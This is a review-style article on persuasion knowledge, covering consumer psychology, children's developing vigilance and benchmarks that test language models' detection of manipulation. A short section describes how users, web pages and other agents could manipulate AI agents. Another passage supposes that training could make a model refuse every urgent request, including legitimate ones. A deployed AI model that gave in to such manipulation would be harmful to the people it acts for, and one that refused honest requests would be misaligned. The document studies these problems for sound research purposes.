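# Persuasion knowledge and the detection of manipulative intent by language model agents

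## What persuasion knowledge is and what it would mean for an agent to have it

Persuasion knowledge is what someone knows about the tactics persuaders use, the motives behind them and how to respond. For example, a shopper may have learned that "only two left" may not reflect the actual stock. The term comes from consumer psychology. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) describe how people develop this knowledge from childhood on and use it to cope with attempts to influence them. Most of the evidence still concerns advertising and selling.

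Language models now read sales pitches, and some spend money or change accounts on a person's behalf. Whether they can acquire persuasion knowledge is partly an empirical question, but the answer depends first on what that knowledge consists of, because other traits can produce the same behavior. A target who turns down a bad offer may have recognized the seller's tactics, or may know a lot about the product, or may distrust everyone.

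### Two parties and three stores of knowledge

Friestad and Wright objected that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics. Their model has two parties, a persuader and a target. They call the persuader an "agent", a word that now more often means an AI system. The persuader wants to change what the target believes, feels or does. The target may want, for example, a reliable car at a fair price, or just to leave the showroom without an argument.

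The target draws on three kinds of knowledge. Topic knowledge concerns the subject of the message, such as what a timing belt is and what it costs to replace one. Knowledge of the persuader concerns this dealer, who works on commission and has a poor local reputation. Persuasion knowledge concerns how people influence others, such as the fact that dealers sometimes invent a rival buyer to hurry people along. *The Washing Knowledge Model*, by Nielsen, Bellger and Siems, explains that the persuader has a matching set, with knowledge of the target in place of knowledge of the persuader. The paper also distinguishes the episode, meaning the conversation or advertisement that the target directly observes, from the attempt, which is the target's interpretation of what the persuader is doing and may span many messages. Whatever the target then does counts as coping, which can include buying the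 car if it is good.

*The influence of advertising on compulsive buying* says that persuasion knowledge includes beliefs about marketers' goals and tactics, about how effective and appropriate those tactics are, and about the target's own goals and ways of coping. The beliefs about appropriateness matter because a person can recognise a tactic and expect it to work, yet find nothing wrong with it.

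### Change of meaning

Friestad and Wright use the term "change of meaning" for the moment when someone recognizes an action as a persuasion tactic. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* (Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater, 2024) gives the example of a diner who looks up a restaurant on Yelp and finds no hygiene grade. At first she assumes this is an oversight or a glitch and reads on. Then it occurs to her that the restaurant might have left out the grade because it is bad. The page has not changed, but she now sees the omission as deliberate and treats it as evidence about the kitchen and the owner. She may look again at the photographs of clean worktops. She can then ask for the grade, go elsewhere, or decide that she does not care.

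Economists reach the same suspicion through a longer argument called unravelling. Suppose restaurants' hygiene scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and owners can withhold their scores but not lie about them. A diner who sees no score might guess 50. But an owner with more than 50 would gain by publishing, so the hidden scores must lie below 50 and average 25. An owner with 40 would then publish as well, and the reasoning repeats until the diner assumes that a hidden score is 0. People seldom carry the reasoning that far unaided. Gurney and colleagues cite work by Brown and coauthors, which found that films studios had withheld from critics before release did better at the box office than films of similar quality that critics had reviewed. A diner with persuasion knowledge can skip these steps, needing only to recognise that somebody left the score out for a reason.

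Someone who has persuasion knowledge may not think of it at the right time. In experiments by Gurney and colleagues, participants imagined choosing a restaurant for dinner with friends. Some saw a Yelp-style listing and others got the same information through a conversation. When the hygiene grade was missing, people who got the conversation rated the restaurant lower and were more likely to remember the omission than people who saw the listing. The effect appeared with a recorded phone call, an unfolding chat and a written script, and it persisted when the Google Assistant replaced the restaurant's host. Gurney and colleagues attribute it to participants' intuitions about why the information was missing. Presumably the people reading the listing knew just as much about restaurants with something to hide but didn't think of it in that format. According to Nielsen and colleagues, Campbell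 and Kirmani had found something similar in face-to-face selling, where customers are less likely to use what they know when the seller's motive is hard to see and the situation already taxes their attention.

### Vigilance, scepticism and topic knowledge

Epistemic vigilance is the concept closest to persuasion knowledge. It means checking both a source and its message before believing the message. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have a suite of mental mechanisms for it. They reason that hearers want true and relevant information, while speakers want to produce some effect on their hearers, and the statement most likely to produce that effect need not be true. Without some defence against this, hearers would no longer benefit from listening.

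Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust, but not with blind trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people aren't afraid of colliding because everyone keeps some watch on everyone else. Being vigilant towards a source means judging both her competence (does she know?) and her benevolence (does she mean to share what she knows?). These judgments vary with the occasion. In Sperber and colleagues' example, one can trust Joan about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Allowing for Joan's incentives is motivational vigilance, the part of vigilance that involves weighing a speaker's intentions.

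Not everyone accepts that people are this watchful. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his coworkers gave participants made-up statements about Hopi words, each followed by a signal of "true" or "false". Participants who were distracted during the signal later remembered false statements as true, which suggested that people believe a statement first and check it afterwards. Sperber and colleagues reply that checking a statement like "A Monishna is a star" was not worth the effort, because it made no difference to anyone if it was false. When Hasson and coworkers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as that Patrick is a good father, participants no longer accepted them automatically. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian questions whether vigilance explains why communication is reliable, and Sperber (2013) argues in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* that it largely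 does. *In Trust We Trust* takes a middle position, that people are much worse at detecting deception than they think, but become more vigilant when the stakes are high or the speaker may gain by deceiving them, usually enough to avoid exploitation.

Persuasion knowledge and epistemic vigilance both concern motives, but each also covers cases the other does not. Epistemic vigilance is protection against being misinformed, so it also applies to an honest friend who has the train times wrong, even though the friend is not trying to persuade anyone. Persuasion knowledge also applies to influence that asserts nothing. A puppy in a toilet paper advertisement makes no claim that anyone could check, but most viewers know it is there to make the product more appealing.

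General scepticism is a readiness to doubt, and people can have plenty of it without knowing anything about persuasion. In *Lay Theories of Manipulation*, Khon, Johnson and Hang (2020) report five studies of why some consumers see manipulation where there is none. People with a strong motive to make sense of their surroundings detected persuasion both where it existed and where it did not, while people with a greater ability to do so had more accurate beliefs. *How Age and Disclosures of Sponsored Influencer Videos Affect Adolescents’ Knowledge* separates conceptual knowledge (this is advertising, and it is meant to persuade) from attitudinal knowledge, which is a critical or sceptical attitude to advertising. The first often triggers the second, as Boerman and coworkers found with adults reading sponsored Facebook posts, but calling both "knowledge" has probably blurred the difference. Blanket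 distrust is the extreme form of scepticism and means rejecting honest and manipulative influence alike.

Topic knowledge is the biggest confound in tests of persuasion knowledge. A refrigerator engineer can reject a false claim about energy use without knowing why the salesman made it, and a customer who knows nothing about refrigerators may still notice that the salesman is steering her away from the cheap one. Language models are trained on text about almost every topic, so if a test consists of false claims, a model can pass by knowing the facts. Its score would then be a poor guide to how it would fare against a seller whose every statement is true.

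### Persuasion and manipulation

*Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* describes persuasion as ranging from subtle suggestion through profit-driven advertising to manipulation and deception. Philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts of it into three rough families, and each has trouble with some cases.

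On one view, manipulation bypasses reason, typically because the influence is hidden. This fits subliminal messages and misdirection but fits poorly with nagging and guilt trips, which people usually notice. Broadening the definition to cover any non-rational influence would make graphic pictures of what smoking does to lungs count as manipulation, and even dressing up for a job interview. A rival view treats manipulation as trickery: the manipulator gets the target into a faulty state of mind, as Iago does to Othello. That state may be a false belief, misplaced attention or an emotion that does not suit the situation. This view also leaves out nagging, along with peer pressure and emotional blackmail. A third view treats these as paradigm cases and sees manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion, though most of its proponents claim only that some manipulation works by pressure.

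For testing a target, manipulative intent can mean the aim of getting the target to act for the persuader's benefit by means that bypass or mislead the target's judgement. This definition borrows from the first two families, but it is unclear whether it covers some kinds of open pressure. For example, a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and the nagging might bypass a parent's judgement or merely wear it down.

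A doctor who tells a patient that her appendix is close to bursting and that she must decide about surgery within the hour is using urgency, one of the most familiar persuasion tactics. So is a salesman who says the price goes up at six. A target that only looked for time pressure would treat the two alike. But if the doctor is telling the truth, the patient's fear suits her situation, and she needs to know the deadline to decide well. Robert Noggle, one of the trickery theorists in the Stanford entry, holds that an emotion is faulty when it is inappropriate to the circumstances, so hers is not faulty. If the doctor instead knew the pain was harmless and the hospital paid him by the operation, the same words would be manipulative. The patient cannot tell these cases apart by the wording. She needs topic knowledge (from a scan or a second opinion) or knowledge of the persuader, such as who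 pays him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two harder cases. In one, a physician lets a patient see that refusing a drug will upset the physician. In the other, a surgeon mentions a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate because more patients then agree. Defenders of the surgeon point out that one of the two figures has to come first. The reply is that passengers in a crowded subway car cannot avoid bumping into each other, but this does not excuse a passenger who uses the crush to knock a rival for a job out of the closing doors. If the surgeon is acting wholly for the patient's good, she lacks manipulative intent as defined above, though some philosophers would still call the framing manipulative. Anyone who builds a test from such cases and gives each a single correct label is therefore taking a side in a dispute that philosophers have not settled.

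### What the research on people supports

Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, credit the field with examining effects relevant to traditional media advertising, but call for more theory about why those effects occur. They suggest looking to dual-process accounts, which separate quick automatic thinking from slow deliberate thinking. They also want the research to cover content marketing, where a company places its message inside an article or a programme. This is difficult for the original model because Friestad and Wright made it a condition that the target recognises the persuasive intent, and content marketing often works because the target does not. According to Nielsen and colleagues, Isaac and Calder hold that people may still respond through implicit associations or broad beliefs about the media, without consciously noticing an attempt. In an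 earlier working paper, *Persuasion Knowledge in an Evolving Media Landscape*, Isaac and Calder (2023) had already proposed adding to the model people's knowledge of media marketing and the situational cues that activate it.

The other main dispute is whether persuasion knowledge must make people resist. Much evidence points that way. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues pooled 61 papers, with 57 separate data sets, on the effects of labelling content as sponsored. The labels increased persuasion knowledge, resistance and recognition of the advertising, and they lowered credibility and people's opinion of both the brand and the source. This is good evidence that pointing out a persuasive purpose makes people warier on average, but it is weaker evidence about persuasion knowledge in general. Because the label tells readers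 that the content is advertising, the result doesn't show how many would have noticed by themselves. Sponsored content also tends to look like something else, so readers may be objecting to the disguise that the label reveals.

Isaac and Grayson (2017), in *Beyond Skepticism*, show that persuasion knowledge can also have the opposite effect and make a message more credible. Across four studies, when the persuader used a credible tactic, people who accessed their persuasion knowledge could come to think better of the persuader and the offer. A buyer who knows how sellers usually hide defects, for instance, has reason to be impressed by a seller who hands over an independent inspection report. Isaac and Grayson argue that this agrees with the 1994 model, and they seem to be right, because the model treats coping as whatever serves the target's own goals.

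Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, write that detecting a tactic changes its meaning, and that this *may* lead to resistance. A resisting target can contest the content of the message, its source, or the tactic itself. Contesting the source takes the least effort because it involves a single cue, but it is also the crudest response because it rejects anything true the source said. They link all three responses mainly to a concern about deception. A real lesson about a tactic can also end in blanket distrust. They cite Darke and Ritchie's argument that people may generalise from one bad experience to the belief that all advertising is untruthful.

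Part of the disagreement may come from measurement. Nielsen and colleagues, citing a review by Ham and coworkers, note that researchers have no standard measure of persuasion knowledge. Some studies measure a person's lasting, general understanding of persuasion. Others measure whether a particular message has activated that understanding at a given moment. A person can score high on the first and low on the second, like the diner who knows about restaurants with dirty kitchens but scrolls past the missing grade. Counting refusals is not a safe substitute for either measure, given Isaac and Grayson's result.

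### Where persuaders reach an agent

An agent is a language model that takes actions for someone. Software around the model gives it a task and some tools, perhaps a browser, a mailbox or a payment form. The model writes its next step, the software carries it out and returns the result as text, and this repeats until the job is done. Anyone who can add to the text the model reads can try to persuade it. A user may flatter a customer-service agent or plead with it for a refund that the rules forbid. A web page may show a false countdown or invented reviews. Sellers may bargain with a shopping agent directly or send agents of their own, and another agent on the same job may press for a shortcut. An agent that works only through text can't see faces or hear hesitation, but this may be less of a disadvantage than it seems, because the studies that Sperber and colleagues survey show that people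 are poor at spotting lies from such signs. A more important difference from the shopper in the showroom is that when an agent is manipulated, someone else usually bears the loss.

### Five tests

An agent that can define false urgency on request has only part of persuasion knowledge as Friestad and Wright model it. Five questions address the parts separately.

1. Does the agent recognise tactics? Given a message, it should identify the false deadline or the borrowed authority, and it should find no tactic in a message that contains none.

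2. Does it infer motives? The two doctors above use identical words. An agent that understands motives should judge them differently once it learns what each knows and how the hospital is paid, and a formal model of such inference gives a standard for how large the difference ought to be.

3. Does it use both unprompted when acting? Someone asks the agent to book a table, and the best-looking restaurant shows no hygiene grade. Nobody mentions persuasion. The test is whether the omission affects what the agent does, for example by leading it to look up the grade before it books.

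4. Does it accept honest influence? The truthful doctor should get her operation, and a user who correctly points out the agent's mistake should get a correction. Refusing everyone would protect an agent from every manipulator and fail this test completely, which is why the scoring has to separate sensitivity (telling honest from manipulative influence) from response bias (a general readiness or reluctance to yield).

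5. Does the ability carry over to tactics the agent was not taught? Persuaders change their methods once targets catch on, so a memorised list goes out of date. This is awkward to test in a language model, whose training text probably includes sales manuals, fraud warnings and a fair amount of consumer psychology. The tester has to hold back whole kinds of tactic from any further training, since new wordings of a familiar trick would show only that the agent can see past the wording.

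## How children learn to see through persuasion

Children acquire the parts of persuasion knowledge at different ages, over roughly a decade. Most of the research concerns television advertising, where psychologists call this knowledge "advertising literacy". They usually ask whether a child can tell an advert from a programme, knows that adverts exist to sell something, knows that they work by changing her mind, and can explain particular tactics. Wright, Friestad and Boush (2005) complained in *The Development of Marketplace Persuasion Knowledge in Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults* that empirical work on this had been scarce for two decades, and called for studies based on richer models of what children know. Separate experiments, mostly with puppets and hiding games, test when children start to allow for a speaker's motives.

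### Adverts and their purpose

At around age eight, most children can tell television adverts from programmes and increasingly understand what adverts are for (Rozendaal, Buijs and van Reijmersdal, 2016, *Strengthening Children's Advertising Defenses*). Younger children may know more than they can explain. *Young children's knowledge of television advertising* tested 73 children non-verbally and found some implicit understanding of advertising and self-promotion from the age of four. Interviews probably overestimate the age at which children begin to understand adverts, because they require a child to put somebody else's purpose into words.

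Children's ability to recognise adverts depends on the medium. *Children’s recognition of advertisements on television and on Web pages* suggests that young children are far worse at spotting them on a web page than on television. Packer, Croker and colleagues (2022), in *Advertising and Young People’s Critical Reasoning Abilities*, reviewed 38 articles on children and teenagers and found that understanding of advertising was lower for digital formats, especially "advergames", which are games built around a brand. In one of the studies, only 48.5% of 7- to 11-year-olds recognised an advergame as advertising. A jingle or an animated character often marks the start of a television advert break, but a branded game has no such boundary, so the child has to think about who made it and why.

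Researchers, including Moses and Baldwin in 2005, distinguish an advert's selling intent, the aim of getting people to buy the product, from its persuasive intent, the aim of changing what they think or feel about the product so that they come to want it. Children tend to grasp selling intent first. Packer and colleagues cite an Australian study by Carter and coworkers in which 594 children aged 4 to 12 watched a McDonald's commercial. Understanding grew with age, but even among the 11- and 12-year-olds, only 40% understood the persuasive intent. In another study in their review, the figure was 1% for ages 7 to 9 and 12% for ages 10 to 12. Such a large difference between children of nearly the same age suggests that the result depends heavily on how researchers ask the question.

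Age is only a rough guide to children's understanding. Of the studies that compared age groups, eight found that understanding rose with age and four found no effect. In another, 12- to 14-year-olds were better than 15- and 16-year-olds at recognising a sponsored YouTube video as advertising.

Children probably learn to recognise persuasive intent late because doing so requires reasoning about other people's minds. A child can learn that adverts sell things much as she learns that bakers sell bread. But to see that an advertiser is trying to make her like something, she has to think about what someone else wants her to think. This draws on theory of mind, the ability to work out other people's beliefs, desires and intentions. *Development and Persuasion Understanding* notes that some theorists think this ability, rather than age itself, determines whether children understand persuasion.

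Explaining a tactic also requires a child to connect a feature of the advert with an effect on its audience. The studies that Packer and colleagues reviewed mostly measured recognition and intent, so they reveal little about when children can do this. A survey described by CCAM (2012), a research centre in Amsterdam, covered six tactics: repetition, product demonstrations, popularity with peers, humour, celebrities and premiums (such as the free toy in the box). Rozendaal, Buijzen and Valkenburg first asked 34 advertisers of children's products what effects they intended each tactic to have, and then surveyed 209 children. A child's explanation, such as that a joke is there to make people like the cereal, can then be checked against what the advertisers said they intended.

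### Learning that speakers may mislead

Children have to deal with people who might lie to them well before they understand adverts. *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception* (Mascaro and Sperber, 2009) reports three studies with children aged three to five. Three-year-olds already preferred to believe a benevolent speaker over a malevolent one. Children did not understand until four that a statement was false when it came from someone the experimenter had called a liar. At around four, they also began to recognise a lie when they knew only that the speaker intended to deceive them, and they kept getting better at this through their fifth and sixth years.

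The tasks differ in how much the child has to work out. If she knows that a puppet always lies, she can assume the opposite of what it says. If she knows only that the puppet doesn't want her to find the prize, she has to infer that it will say something false. Reviewing such experiments in *The pragmatic role of trust in young children’s interpretation of unfamiliar signals*, Mascaro and Sperber (2019) report that three-year-olds still believed an informant described as always lying. Four-year-olds did not, but they still believed an informant who did not want to help them.

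Three-year-olds learn little from being fooled. Mascaro and Morin (2014), in *Gullible's travel*, describe an experiment by Couillard and Woodward in which a sticker lay under one of two bowls and an adult always pointed to the empty one. The experimenter had told the children that this adult was "tricky" and would keep the sticker if they chose the wrong bowl. Even after ten rounds, with the sticker's location revealed each time, the youngest children had not learned to choose the other bowl. Three-year-olds are just as trusting at hide-and-seek. Some announce where they will hide, or tell the other players where to hide when it is their own turn to seek.

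Mascaro and Morin consider three explanations. They prefer the first, that three-year-olds have most of the abilities they need but take it for granted that people tell the truth. The second is that children realise the adult is misleading them but lack the self-control to ignore a pointing finger. Self-control does improve at around four, but Heyman and coworkers found no robust correlation between self-control and vigilance in five studies, and three-year-olds readily reject a confident statement that contradicts what they can see. The third is that children can't yet think about false statements or beliefs, but two-year-olds contradict people and make jokes by calling things by the wrong names. In *Optimistic expectations about communication explain children's difficulties*, Mascaro, Morin and Sperber (2016) apply the first explanation to young children's trouble with hiding and lying.

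Mascaro tested this explanation by telling three-year-olds that an informant's statement was "not true". They rejected it and worked out where the object was. But when asked what the informant had said, many wrongly recalled that he had pointed to the right place. They did not make this error when recalling which box he had touched. Remembering past deceit seems to take more than a good memory, since a child who remembers a lie as the truth has no reason to distrust the liar next time.

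Theory of mind probably still matters. PsyPost's *Understanding others' thoughts enables young kids to lie* reports an experiment with 42 children aged about three. All of them had told the truth in all ten rounds of a game that they could win only by lying. Some were then trained in theory of mind. For example, they opened a pencil box, found no pencils inside, and had to say what another person would expect to find in it. The others did exercises about quantities. The theory-of-mind training enabled honest children to lie, which suggests that lack of a motive was not the only reason they had told the truth before.

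Children who learn to avoid a misleading signal may not have learned to distrust whoever gives it. In Mascaro and Sperber's 2019 paper, 25 three- and four-year-olds looked for a woollen pompom in one of two boxes while a "mean" puppet always put a square of white paper on the empty one. In the first two rounds, before they saw any results, the children chose the marked box 62% of the time. In the last two of the ten rounds, they chose it 16% of the time. Then a "nice" puppet took over, and the experimenter explained that it wanted them to find the pompom. If the children had merely distrusted the mean puppet, they should now have chosen the marked box, but they did so only 20% of the time.

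Mascaro and Sperber conclude that the children still trusted the mean puppet and had decided that the paper meant "empty". They may be right, but the children might also have got into the habit of picking the unmarked box. It isn't certain that they trusted the paper at first, because 62% was not significantly above chance. On any of these readings, someone who counted only how often the children avoided the marked box would have wrongly concluded that they were vigilant.

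Mascaro and Morin point out that children begin to spend more time with their peers at around four, which may explain why their trust declines at that age. Caregivers usually want what is good for a child, so believing them is fairly safe, but other children are more likely to deceive her for their own benefit. *Epistemology for Beginners* adds that a child can choose her playmates but not her parents, which gives her a reason to learn who is reliable. This explanation is plausible but remains a conjecture, because lying and performance on standard tests of false belief also change at about the same age.

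### Allowing for self-interest

Many persuaders have something to gain but are neither mean nor known liars. Mills and Keil (2005), in *The Development of Cynicism*, told children stories with ambiguous endings in which a character made a claim either for or against his or her own interest. For example, a runner might say that she won, or that she lost, a race that was too close to call. The 60 children were in three groups, with average ages of six, eight and ten. The older children discounted self-serving claims and accepted those that went against the speaker's interest, while the six-year-olds were more inclined to believe the self-serving claims.

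Yet The Psychologist reports that when children in a second experiment had to explain false claims, even six-year-olds tended to call a claim a lie if it suited the speaker and a mistake if it did not, as adults do. They could use a motive to explain a claim they knew was false, but not to doubt one that might be true. Only the 12-year-olds often chose a third explanation, that people's wishes can bias them unintentionally.

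A salesman on commission may sincerely believe that the more expensive boiler is the better one. A child who thinks that people either lie or tell the truth has no reason to doubt him once he seems honest. To see through this kind of persuasion, she needs a more advanced theory of mind, which includes understanding that desires can distort beliefs.

### Knowing without resisting

Researchers have widely assumed that children give in to advertising because their advertising literacy is immature. Hoek et al. (2020) cite Deborah John's 1999 review, among other work, for this view. In *Do children's cognitive advertising defenses reduce their desire for advertised products?*, Rozendaal, Buijzen and Valkenburg surveyed 296 children aged 8 to 12 because they thought the assumption lacked evidence. In *Reconsidering advertising literacy as a defense against advertising effects* (2011), Rozendaal,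 Lapierre and colleagues went further and argued that conceptual knowledge of advertising is not an effective defence, because modern adverts appeal mainly to feelings and children watch them without much thought. A child can therefore know what adverts are for but never think of it while watching one.

ChangeLab Solutions' *Child development and interactive marketing*, a brief by Moses, similarly distinguishes between having general knowledge, working out how it applies to a particular case, and acting on it. Adults as well as children fail to use what they know. Working out how knowledge applies depends partly on memory. Rozendaal and colleagues describe children under 12 as "cued processors", who need a prompt to recall what they know. Acting on knowledge seems to need self-control, since Hoek et al. found that inhibitory control, the capacity to hold back an impulse, is important in countering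 the effects of advertising. Self-control may therefore matter more when children see an appealing advert than it did in the hiding games.

Packer and colleagues found seven studies that tested whether children who understood an advert better were less swayed by it. In five of them, better understanding made no difference to how much the children liked the brand or product. Among the exceptions in the review, Tarabashkina and coworkers showed 175 children aged 7 to 13 a pop-up advert for a cookie during an internet search session, and those who better understood its persuasive intent liked the cookie less. Packer and colleagues also pooled nine studies and found that adverts improved attitudes by about 0.4 standard deviations. The effect was positive both for children up to 12 and for older ones. Seven studies are not many, and liking is an imperfect measure of whether an advert swayed a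 child, because a child can understand an ice cream advert completely and still like ice cream.

The 2016 trial by Rozendaal and colleagues tested whether warning children about advertising makes them more sceptical of an advert. The researchers showed 159 Dutch children aged 8 to 10 part of a television series, followed by a break that included an advert for Nutella. Some children first heard a cartoon monster warn them that commercials want people to like and buy products. Others heard it warn that commercials are not always fair and sometimes tell untruths, and a control group heard neither. On a four-point scale, scepticism about the advert averaged 2.76 after the warning about untruths, compared with 2.17 in the control group and 2.06 after the warning about selling. The selling warning may have failed because children mostly already knew that adverts are meant to sell, as awareness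 of selling intent averaged 3.27 out of 4 in the control group.

Neither warning had a significant direct effect on how much the children wanted Nutella. Rozendaal and colleagues report an indirect effect, in which the warning about untruths raised scepticism and more sceptical children wanted Nutella less. But the link between scepticism and desire is a correlation, and children who didn't like Nutella may have been readier to doubt its advert. The questions about scepticism also closely resembled the warning (one asked whether the advert "tells things that are untrue"), so some children may just have repeated what the monster told them. The trial didn't compare honest adverts with misleading ones, so it can't show whether the warned children had become better judges or only more suspicious.

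A notice that a video is advertising can increase children's understanding without affecting their desire for the product. *Disclosing Influencer Marketing on YouTube to Children* compared 50 children who saw no notice with 28 who saw one and remembered it. The average score for understanding selling intent was 2.66 without the notice and 3.92 with it, and understanding of persuasive intent was also higher with it. Attitude to the brand was practically the same (4.45 and 4.46), as was desire for the product (3.54 and 3.39). The children who remembered the notice were also much more likely to remember the brand. They may have been paying closer attention to the video, so the notice may explain less of the difference in understanding than these scores suggest.

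Lessons in advertising literacy have had some better results. Packer and colleagues doubt that such lessons would protect children, but their review did not cover them, and the doubt is extrapolated from other studies. *Promoting Resilience to Food Commercials Decreases Susceptibility to Unhealthy Food Decision-Making* (2020) reports that a short video lesson made children less susceptible when they chose food. The video contained six food commercials, each followed by two spoken statements. Some explained what advertisers want and encouraged doubt, and others aimed to make the children like the commercials less.

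An earlier pilot, *Food Advertising Literacy Training Reduces the Importance of Taste*, gave children four sessions over a week, two in the laboratory and two at home. Taste mattered less to their choices afterwards, but they had done the same choice task before the training, so familiarity with it might explain part of the change. The 2020 lesson combined explanation with discouragement, so its success may not have come from better understanding. Overall, the evidence suggests that children's understanding is easier to improve than their resistance, and that changing how they feel about adverts may increase resistance more than explaining adverts to them.

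### How people learn it, and what a model gets instead

People acquire persuasion knowledge in several ways. One is being fooled, though young children seem to learn little from it. Explicit feedback works better. Three-year-olds can reject a false statement as soon as someone tells them it is false. Adults also teach children through warnings and lessons, and children learn how deception works by trying it on others. Lying and vigilance towards lies develop at about the same age, but this doesn't show that practice at lying makes a child better at catching liars. Time with peers may help with all of this by giving children more deceivers to deal with and more reason to remember them.

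Children seem to learn to explain persuasive tactics late, but a language model's training text already contains such explanations, so the model may be able to define false urgency before it has ever had to deal with an urgent request. A ten-year-old who can explain why a cereal company hires a footballer can almost certainly also tell that she is watching an advert. The same explanation from a model is much weaker evidence that it can recognise an advert, because the model could have learned the explanation from text and still be unable to notice such an advert while doing something else.

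Developers then usually train the model further by rewarding some of its responses over others, which is the closest it gets to the feedback a child receives. The experiment with the paper marker shows that feedback can teach the wrong rule. Children learned that the paper meant "empty", or just to avoid it, and kept following that rule when the puppet was nice. Similarly, a model that loses reward whenever it gives in to a false deadline might learn to refuse anything urgent, including a request from a doctor whose patient really does need surgery within the hour.

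Models also learn from experience differently than children do. A child whose older cousin tricks her out of her sweets may remember it the next time he proposes a swap. A model usually retains nothing from a conversation unless the software around it keeps notes or its developers later train it on the transcript. But developers can give a model far more practice than any child gets, by staging thousands of deceptions and by having the model play the persuader and learn whether the target gave in.

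Children fail to use what they know partly because their self-control and working memory are still developing. A model might fail in the same way for quite different reasons, and it won't simply grow out of them. Children also start out among people who mostly wish them well, and they have their own wants to protect when they meet people who don't. A model in public use may meet both honest users and swindlers on its first day, usually with someone else's interests at stake. So it would mean little to call a model as vigilant as a six-year-old, since it might explain unintentional bias as well as a 12-year-old and still look under whichever bowl the tricky adult pointed to.

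## Recognising persuasion tactics in what others say

Researchers test whether language models recognise persuasion tactics in much the same way as psychologists use adverts to test children. They show the model a conversation and ask whether anyone in it is manipulating anyone else and, if so, with which tactic. They then score its answers against labels that people have already given the conversation. Nobody is trying to persuade the model itself, so these tests measure only recognition.

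### Film scripts

For *MentalManip* (2024), Wang, Yang and colleagues collected 4,000 dialogues from film scripts. They define mental manipulation as using language to influence or control someone's psychological state for the manipulator's benefit, a definition broad enough to include much ordinary selling. Manipulation is uncommon even in films, so they first searched a much larger collection, using 175 phrases typical of manipulators and a classifier trained to pick out suspicious dialogues. Three students then read each dialogue and, if they thought it manipulative, chose from a list of 11 techniques that includes denial, intimidation, feigned innocence and playing the victim. They could also mark the weakness being exploited, such as naivety or low self-esteem.

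The students often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.596, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues therefore made a second version with only the 2,915 dialogues on which all three students gave the same verdict.

The models of the time did badly even on these. The students had unanimously judged 899 of the dialogues not manipulative, but GPT-4 Turbo flagged 312 of them as manipulative and Llama-2-13B flagged 879. Wang and colleagues noticed that models tended to mistake swearing and general nastiness for manipulation. On the test portion of this version, GPT-4 Turbo was right 66% of the time. A program that always answered "manipulative" would have been right 69% of the time, because manipulative dialogues outnumber the others by more than two to one.

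Naming the technique was harder still. GPT-4 Turbo matched the annotators' full list of techniques for only 11% of dialogues. It caught 88% of the cases in which someone played the victim, but only 6% of its "playing the victim" labels were correct. Older trained classifiers also perform poorly on this task. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that checks online content for 23 persuasion techniques in nine languages. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of techniques it finds with the share of its labels that are correct, was about 24 out of 100.

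### Reality television and SELF-PERCEPT

Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025) object in *SELF-PERCEPT* that films follow tropes and that MentalManip contains only conversations between two people. Their dataset, MultiManip, has 220 dialogues from transcripts of *Survivor*, a reality show whose contestants scheme to vote each other out. About half are manipulative, so a model can't score well by always giving the same answer. Five students labelled each dialogue and agreed less than the film annotators had, with a kappa of 0.429. They found shaming and anger fairly easy to label, but had trouble with accusation, denial and feigned innocence.

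SELF-PERCEPT is a two-step prompting method that draws on self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their own attitudes partly from their own behaviour. In the first step, the model lists what each participant says and does, including gestures and tone, and notes where words and actions conflict. In the second, it uses this list to infer what each person really thinks, then decides whether anyone is being manipulative and, if so, which technique they are using. For example, if a contestant sighs while agreeing to a plan, the model records both in the first step and might infer in the second that she resents the plan.

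GPT-4o named the techniques correctly for 27% of the MultiManip dialogues when asked a plain question, 39% when the prompt included a few worked examples, and 42% with the SELF-PERCEPT method. The difference between the last two is only about seven dialogues. SELF-PERCEPT also found fewer of the techniques than ordinary step-by-step reasoning did (20% against 32%), although more of its labels were correct (31% against 21%). Khanna and colleagues emphasise its F1 score of 0.37, but F1 combines the 20% and 31% figures and cannot be higher than both if all three use the same kind of average, so the 42% accuracy is the safer number. The method probably helps a little, but GPT-4o still got most of the dialogues wrong.

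### How newer models do

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*, tested newer models on the unanimous film dialogues, a set of court exchanges, and a set they built from unscripted web videos. Annotators of the video set reached a kappa of 0.52. The table gives the share of manipulative dialogues that each model flagged, followed by the share of honest ones that it flagged by mistake. The second figure is calculated from the scores and test-set counts in the paper.

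| Model | Film scripts | Web videos | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 96% / 80% | 94% / 85% | 46% / 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99% / 82% | 94% / 84% | 40% / 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% / 64% | 71% / 57% | 40% / 1% |

On film scripts, GPT-5 Chat flagged nearly all the manipulative dialogues, but also most of the honest ones. Its overall accuracy was 73%, only a few points better than always answering "manipulative". On courtroom exchanges, it cleared almost all the honest ones but missed more than half of the manipulative ones. A model's readiness to suspect people evidently depends a great deal on the setting. The models may be reacting to tone, since film characters shout and plead while lawyers tend to manipulate witnesses politely. The false alarms on film scripts probably exaggerate the problem, because a filter had already selected the dialogues for seeming suspicious, so even the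 honest ones look somewhat like manipulation.

Prompts can also change how readily a model calls dialogue manipulative. When Gao and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to reason step by step, the share of manipulative film dialogues it caught fell from 62% to 15%, and its false alarm rate fell from about 36% to 6%. The instruction mainly changed the model's response bias, making it reluctant to call anything manipulative, and did little to help it tell manipulative dialogues from others.

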